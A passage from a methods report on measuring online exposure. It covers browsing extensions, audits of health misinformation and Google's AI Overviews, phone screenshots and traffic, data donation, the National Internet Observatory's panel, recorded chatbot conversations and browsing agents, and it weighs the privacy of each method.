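Browsing records can also show how often people reach health misinformation. *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited* (Lyons, King and colleagues, 2026) combined survey answers with the browsing records of 1,059 American adults. Over four weeks, only 13% of them visited any of the 78 health sites the researchers had rated as low-credibility, according to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*. These visits made up 3% of all health browsing, and a tenth of the participants made more than three-quarters of them. Older people were more likely to visit these sites, especially if they also read right-leaning partisan news.

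Google and Facebook sent few people to these sites. Most visitors arrived from another unreliable site or went there directly. This counts against the idea that search engines and feeds are the main routes to such sites, but it doesn't show that the results they displayed were accurate, because the records contain only the pages people opened. Seeing a false claim in a Facebook post, or in a product description on a general shopping site, would not count as a visit to an unreliable health site. To check whether Google or Amazon personalises health misinformation, researchers would need the results people were shown and controls for noise.

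The study also shows that researchers may have to collect a lot of data to find something rare. *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, a related paper, describes tracking data with 9.7 million addresses from 89,562 domains. Few researchers could have listed the 78 unreliable sites in advance. A later study could use that list to record only visits to those sites, but it would miss unreliable sites that opened afterwards.

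### AI-written answers to health questions

False medical claims can also appear in Google's AI Overviews. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google over three days in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of test conversations for which doctors have written marking criteria. Google produced an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions.

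The overviews cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. Compared with those results, they relied more on commercial health publishers and less on government and academic sources. The researchers also used software to check statements against the pages cited for them. After correcting for the software's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of these statements (95% interval 45% to 69%). In one example, an overview advised a parent asking about a child's bumped head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

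The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness when measured against the doctors' criteria. In 2,065 cases, the doctors had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews made such a claim. Google did much better on emergencies, where 95% of the overviews told people to seek care with suitable urgency.

A language model marked the answers, though it agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. The low completeness score is partly due to the test, because its criteria were written for chatbot answers, which were slightly longer. The questions were also longer than ordinary searches, with a median of 31 words. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which recorded people's real searches on all topics, only about 42% triggered an overview. The 96.4% therefore should not be read as the share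 of ordinary health searches that produce one.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. Agnoli and colleagues report that an audit on these subjects found that the vast majority of overviews lacked basic medical safeguards.

Agnoli and colleagues sent their questions through an automated service, so their results show what Google can return without a personal search history, but not whether a long history of searches about diabetes would change the answers. An extension could test this without recording anyone's own health searches. It could send the same prepared questions from each participant's logged-in browser and from two clean browsers, as Hannák and colleagues did with general searches, and save only the answers. Participants would have to accept the risk that Google might add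 the questions to their profiles, and that someone who had never had diabetes could start to see advertisements for insulin.

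## What the browser cannot see, and which other methods can

A woman with diabetes might look up a symptom on her laptop, buy a glucose meter in a shopping app on her phone and watch a video about insulin on her television. A browser extension on the laptop would record only the search. Other methods can record some of what she did on her phone and television, but most of them either miss part of what she saw or capture more of her private life.

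### Phones, televisions and company servers

Phones took up 77% of the time British adults spent online in May 2025, up from 75% a year earlier, according to the communications regulator Ofcom's *Online Nation Report 2025*. Men spent 15% of their online time on a computer, and women 8%. The figures mostly cover personal devices, so they understate computer use at work, but a study limited to computers still misses most of what people see online.

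Chrome's phone version does not support extensions (*Impact of Extensions on Browser Performance*, 2024). Some other phone browsers do, but an extension can read only the pages open in its own browser, whether on a phone or a computer. Phone operating systems keep apps separate, so the extension can't read the Facebook app or a newspaper's app.

Browser extensions cannot record what people watch on television sets, where services such as YouTube and Netflix also personalise what they offer. Ofcom's figures for time online leave out television sets too. According to Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2026* (2026), people in Britain watched an average of 4 hours and 23 minutes of video a day in 2025, including a little over two hours that did not come from broadcasters. Some of that non-broadcast viewing was on phones and computers, and the rest was on televisions.

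Other gaps would remain even if an extension could run on every device. A company keeps its profile of a user on its own servers, along with any data it has bought from brokers. Only the company knows which items its software considered and left out. Suppose a social network chooses 30 posts for a participant's feed from 1,000 candidates, and the *City Gazette*'s tram story is not among the 30. The network may have ranked the story 31st, removed it under some rule or never considered it. The extension's record would be the same in all three cases.

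### Screenshots and phone traffic

Screenshots work with almost any app because they copy what the phone displays. A research app takes a screenshot every few seconds, and software then extracts the text. Researchers don't have to write selectors, but they must work out from the image which words belong to an advertisement and which to a friend's message.

Screenshot studies also collect a huge number of images. The average British adult spends nearly three and a half hours a day online on a phone. One screenshot every five seconds would produce about 2,500 images per person per day, many of them showing private messages. An advertisement that someone scrolls past in two seconds may still not appear in any of them. Continuous screen recording would catch it, but would capture even more private material. Some apps, including many banking apps, block screenshots. This protects participants,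 but researchers need to know that the app was open so they don't mistake a blocked screen for an idle phone.

On Android phones, researchers can instead use accessibility services, which let software read the screen aloud to blind people. These services supply the text directly, so researchers don't have to extract it from an image. The National Internet Observatory's phone app uses them to collect on-screen content, according to *NIO Mobile*. Apple gives outside apps no comparable access on iPhones. Christner and colleagues noted that the two systems require very different research software, and in 2022 they knew of very few working tools for tracking phone use.

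Researchers can also record a phone's internet traffic with a virtual private network (VPN) app, which passes the traffic through software they control. The observatory's VPN collects only metadata, such as which servers an app contacts. These records could show when a shopping app contacted an advertising company, but not which product the ad showed or its price.

To read the content of a phone's traffic, researchers would have to decrypt it, which requires a trusted root certificate on the phone, as it does on a computer. Many apps accept only certificates that their developers have approved, so they stop working when a proxy intercepts their traffic. Decryption is therefore more practical on a researcher's test phone than on a volunteer's phone.

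### Records that people obtain from platforms

In data donation, a participant requests her records from a platform, usually under a legal right of access, and gives some or all of them to researchers. The records cover her use of the platform on every device and can include data the platform received from others.

Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues (2026), in *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?*, used such archives to test whether platforms collect less data about people who pay to avoid advertisements. Two of the researchers opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook and X, used them with advertisements, paid for a month without advertisements and then switched back, requesting an archive at each stage. The first archives contained 25 files that served only advertising, and 16 of these, including all six from X, were still there during the paid month.

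An extension would have recorded that the advertisements disappeared, but not that the companies kept files for targeting them. But an archive contains only what the company chooses to release, so a file missing from it may still exist on the company's servers. The study also covered only the researchers' own accounts, and other users' archives may differ.

Many people who are willing to donate their data never manage to. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* cites a 2024 study of more than 900 German Facebook users, in which about 80% said they would donate and about a third of those, or roughly 27% of the original group, succeeded. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram, so a study that compares platforms may also be comparing different kinds of donors.

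How researchers present a request for data may also affect whether people agree to it. In *Me Among Us*, Chen and Pino (2026) asked 24 students to donate their university calendars after the students had explored charts of the data. Seven of the eight students who saw their own calendar compared with other people's agreed, as did three of the eight who saw only the group's combined data. With such small groups, this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.12), and they estimate that they would have needed about 54 students to test it properly.

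Completed donations can be hard to compare, because platforms design their archives to answer users' requests and can change the format at any time. If a field disappears between 2025 and 2026, researchers might think that people stopped doing something when the platform only stopped reporting it. An archive may also list the videos someone watched but not the ones the platform offered that they ignored.

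Researchers can reduce the intrusion by extracting what they need before the data leave the participant's computer. A donation tool called Dona does this with messages from WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. It keeps the time and length of each message and replaces names with codes, but does not send the text. Researchers can tell whether one friend does most of the writing, but not whether the messages are kind or hostile.

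### Checking the data that platforms supply

Only the platform can supply records of the items it considered and rejected. Vetted researchers can now request these records under European law, but the platform decides how to define and extract them, and outsiders often have nothing to check them against.

*TikTok's Research API* (2025) describes one possible check, in which researchers took video addresses from donated data and requested each video's details through TikTok's official data interface. When the interface returned nothing, its error codes didn't show whether the video had been deleted, came from a private account or was unavailable because of some other problem.

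Suppose researchers ask the interface for details of 1,000 donated video addresses and receive them for 850. If they open the other 150 in an ordinary browser and 100 still play, the interface has left out videos that the public can watch. Researchers who instead ask the interface for every video with a certain hashtag have no donated list to check the reply against, so they cannot tell whether it is complete.

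This check can reveal missing videos, but not whether the platform's internal records are accurate. If a platform reports that it considered the *Gazette*'s story and ranked it 31st, researchers using an extension can confirm only that the story was not among the 30 posts they recorded.

### The National Internet Observatory

The National Internet Observatory combines several of these methods. It began with a $15.7 million grant from the US National Science Foundation and planned to monitor tens of thousands of volunteers, according to Stening's *David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project*. It has collected browsing data from about 10,000 people since November 2022 and has 2,000 to 3,000 active participants, according to the observatory's *For Researchers*.

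Participants answer surveys and install a browser extension on a computer or an app on an Android phone or iPhone. They can join with just the extension or just the app, so researchers may get only part of someone's online activity. Android phones may shut the app down to save battery unless the participant changes the settings, and the app doesn't run on iPads.

Keeping participants is expensive. Quintana Mathé's presentation of the project's 2024 data, *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet*, put the average cost at about $50 per participant and the average loss at about 21% a month. At that rate, about half of any group would be gone after three months, and about 6% would be left after a year. The sample was also skewed. Of active participants, 7% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of the US population, and 46% described themselves as liberal to some degree, compared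 with 33% in a national survey.

A permanent panel saves other researchers from building their own tools. Quintana Mathé reports that the team repeated Robertson and colleagues' Google study in a few weeks, when the original had taken years, and found the same pattern. The team then extended the study to Facebook. Unreliable sources made up three times as large a share of the news people reached from Facebook as of the news they reached from Google. These figures count visits, so they don't show how much unreliable news each service displayed.

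The National Internet Observatory doesn't record private browsing windows. Its *FAQ* explains that the data it does collect can't be anonymous, because if a participant searches for her own name, that search becomes part of the data. The researchers therefore can't guarantee that nobody will identify a participant. Before joining, people answer seven questions about the study, including one about this guarantee, and anyone who gets fewer than five right has to try again.

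The rules on deletion are less clear. According to the extension's Chrome store page, participants may ask the team to delete everything collected from their browser, but according to the *FAQ*, the observatory will keep the data associated with them indefinitely, even if they withdraw. People should know which is true before they install the extension.

Academics who want to use the data must complete ethics training, explain their project on a detailed form and have their university sign an agreement. They analyse the data on Northeastern's computers and can take away only results that staff have checked. Each result must cover at least 30 people, and researchers must explain how any groups they compare overlap.

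The rule about overlap prevents anyone from working out one person's data by subtracting one group's total from another's. Suppose a researcher reports that 31 people made an average of 12 visits to a diabetes forum, and that 30 of them made an average of 11.4. Both groups are large enough, but the totals are 372 and 342, so the remaining person must have made 30 visits.

### Recorded conversations with chatbots

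The version history of the National Internet Observatory's browser extension shows that the team added ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, then Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and, in the latest full version, Google's AI Mode. Four versions released after ChatGPT was added include fixes for it, which suggests that keeping up with a changing site takes considerable work. Researchers can already apply for access to participants' conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini, according to the Observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026).

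A recorded chatbot conversation usually reveals more about a person than a recorded news page. Thousands of people may read the same *Gazette* article about diabetes, and a researcher can only guess why any one of them opened it. A participant might tell a chatbot that she has just been diagnosed, that she is afraid to tell her employer and that her brother has the same illness. The recording then captures the reason for her interest, and also health data about her brother, who never joined the study. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship, so researchers should expect to find conversations this personal.

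The usual ways of limiting what an extension captures work badly with chatbots. An allowlist can't separate a request for a recipe from a confession, because both happen on the same site. A selector could copy the chatbot's answers and leave out the participant's messages, but the answers often repeat what she wrote, and researchers can't judge advice without knowing the question.

A study of how much people use chatbots needs only the times and lengths of messages, as in Dona. To test whether chatbots personalise their answers, researchers could use prepared questions, as with health searches, and save only the replies. But if the chatbot draws on earlier conversations, its answer to a harmless question about breakfast might mention a participant's diabetes, so participants should be able to read each reply before sharing it.

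### When software browses for a person

A participant might ask a software agent to find her a suitcase instead of visiting shops herself. The agent is usually a language model that operates a browser. It opens the shops' pages, compares products, and either reports back or makes the purchase. The agent may show her something very different from what the shops showed it.

If an agent uses a participant's own browser, a research extension can usually copy the pages as if she had opened them. Researchers then have to separate her visits from the agent's. Otherwise, a participant whose agent checked 40 suitcases will appear to have looked at them all herself. The observatory's extension tries to detect whether a human is using the browser, which might help, but its store page doesn't mention recording agents' activity. The copied pages may also contain more than the agent processed, since some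 agents work from screenshots and others from a shortened version of the page's code.

If an AI agent runs on its maker's servers, the extension can record only the user's conversation with it. The recording might show that the agent recommended three suitcases, but not the 37 it rejected or the prices and advertisements on their pages. Researchers would need the company's logs to see the rest, or they could give the same task to an agent on their own account and save each step it displays.

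Sites can end up delivering different content to agents and people. Sakib and colleagues found such a difference in tracking code, but it doesn't show that the sites recognised the agents and treated them differently, because one agent tended to accept cookies, which probably explains part of the difference.

To test whether a shop charges agents more, researchers could have people and agents open the same product page at the same time, from the same place and with new accounts. They would need many accounts for both groups, since the shop might be running a random price test. They should also choose the product in advance, because an agent that searches freely may find a more expensive suitcase through the filters it chose, even if the shop treats everyone alike.

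### Choosing the least intrusive method

*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* recommends finding "the least intrusive representation that remains scientifically adequate". For some questions, that means using no participants.

| Research question | Least intrusive adequate method | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Do prices differ by city or device? | Clean automated browsers | Effects of a real person's history |
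| Which companies does a phone app contact? | A test phone with a traffic proxy | Contacts that only real users trigger |
| Does a shop treat agents differently from people? | Researchers' own agents and accounts, run in parallel | Agents that know a user's history |
| Which headlines do people receive on known news sites? | An extension with an allowlist and selectors | Phone apps and unlisted sites |
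| Does a person's history change search results or chatbot answers? | Prepared questions from participants' accounts and clean ones, saving only the replies | The questions people really ask |
| How long do people spend in news apps? | App-use times from the phone | What the apps showed |
| What did a phone app show someone? | Screenshots or on-screen text from that app only, filtered on the phone | Brief items and blocked screens |
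| How often do people use chatbots? | Times and lengths of messages, without the text | What people asked and were told |
| What does a platform store about a person? | Selected files from a donated archive | Anything the company leaves out |
| Which items did a platform consider but not show? | The platform's internal records, checked against donated or recorded data where possible | Errors that outsiders cannot check |
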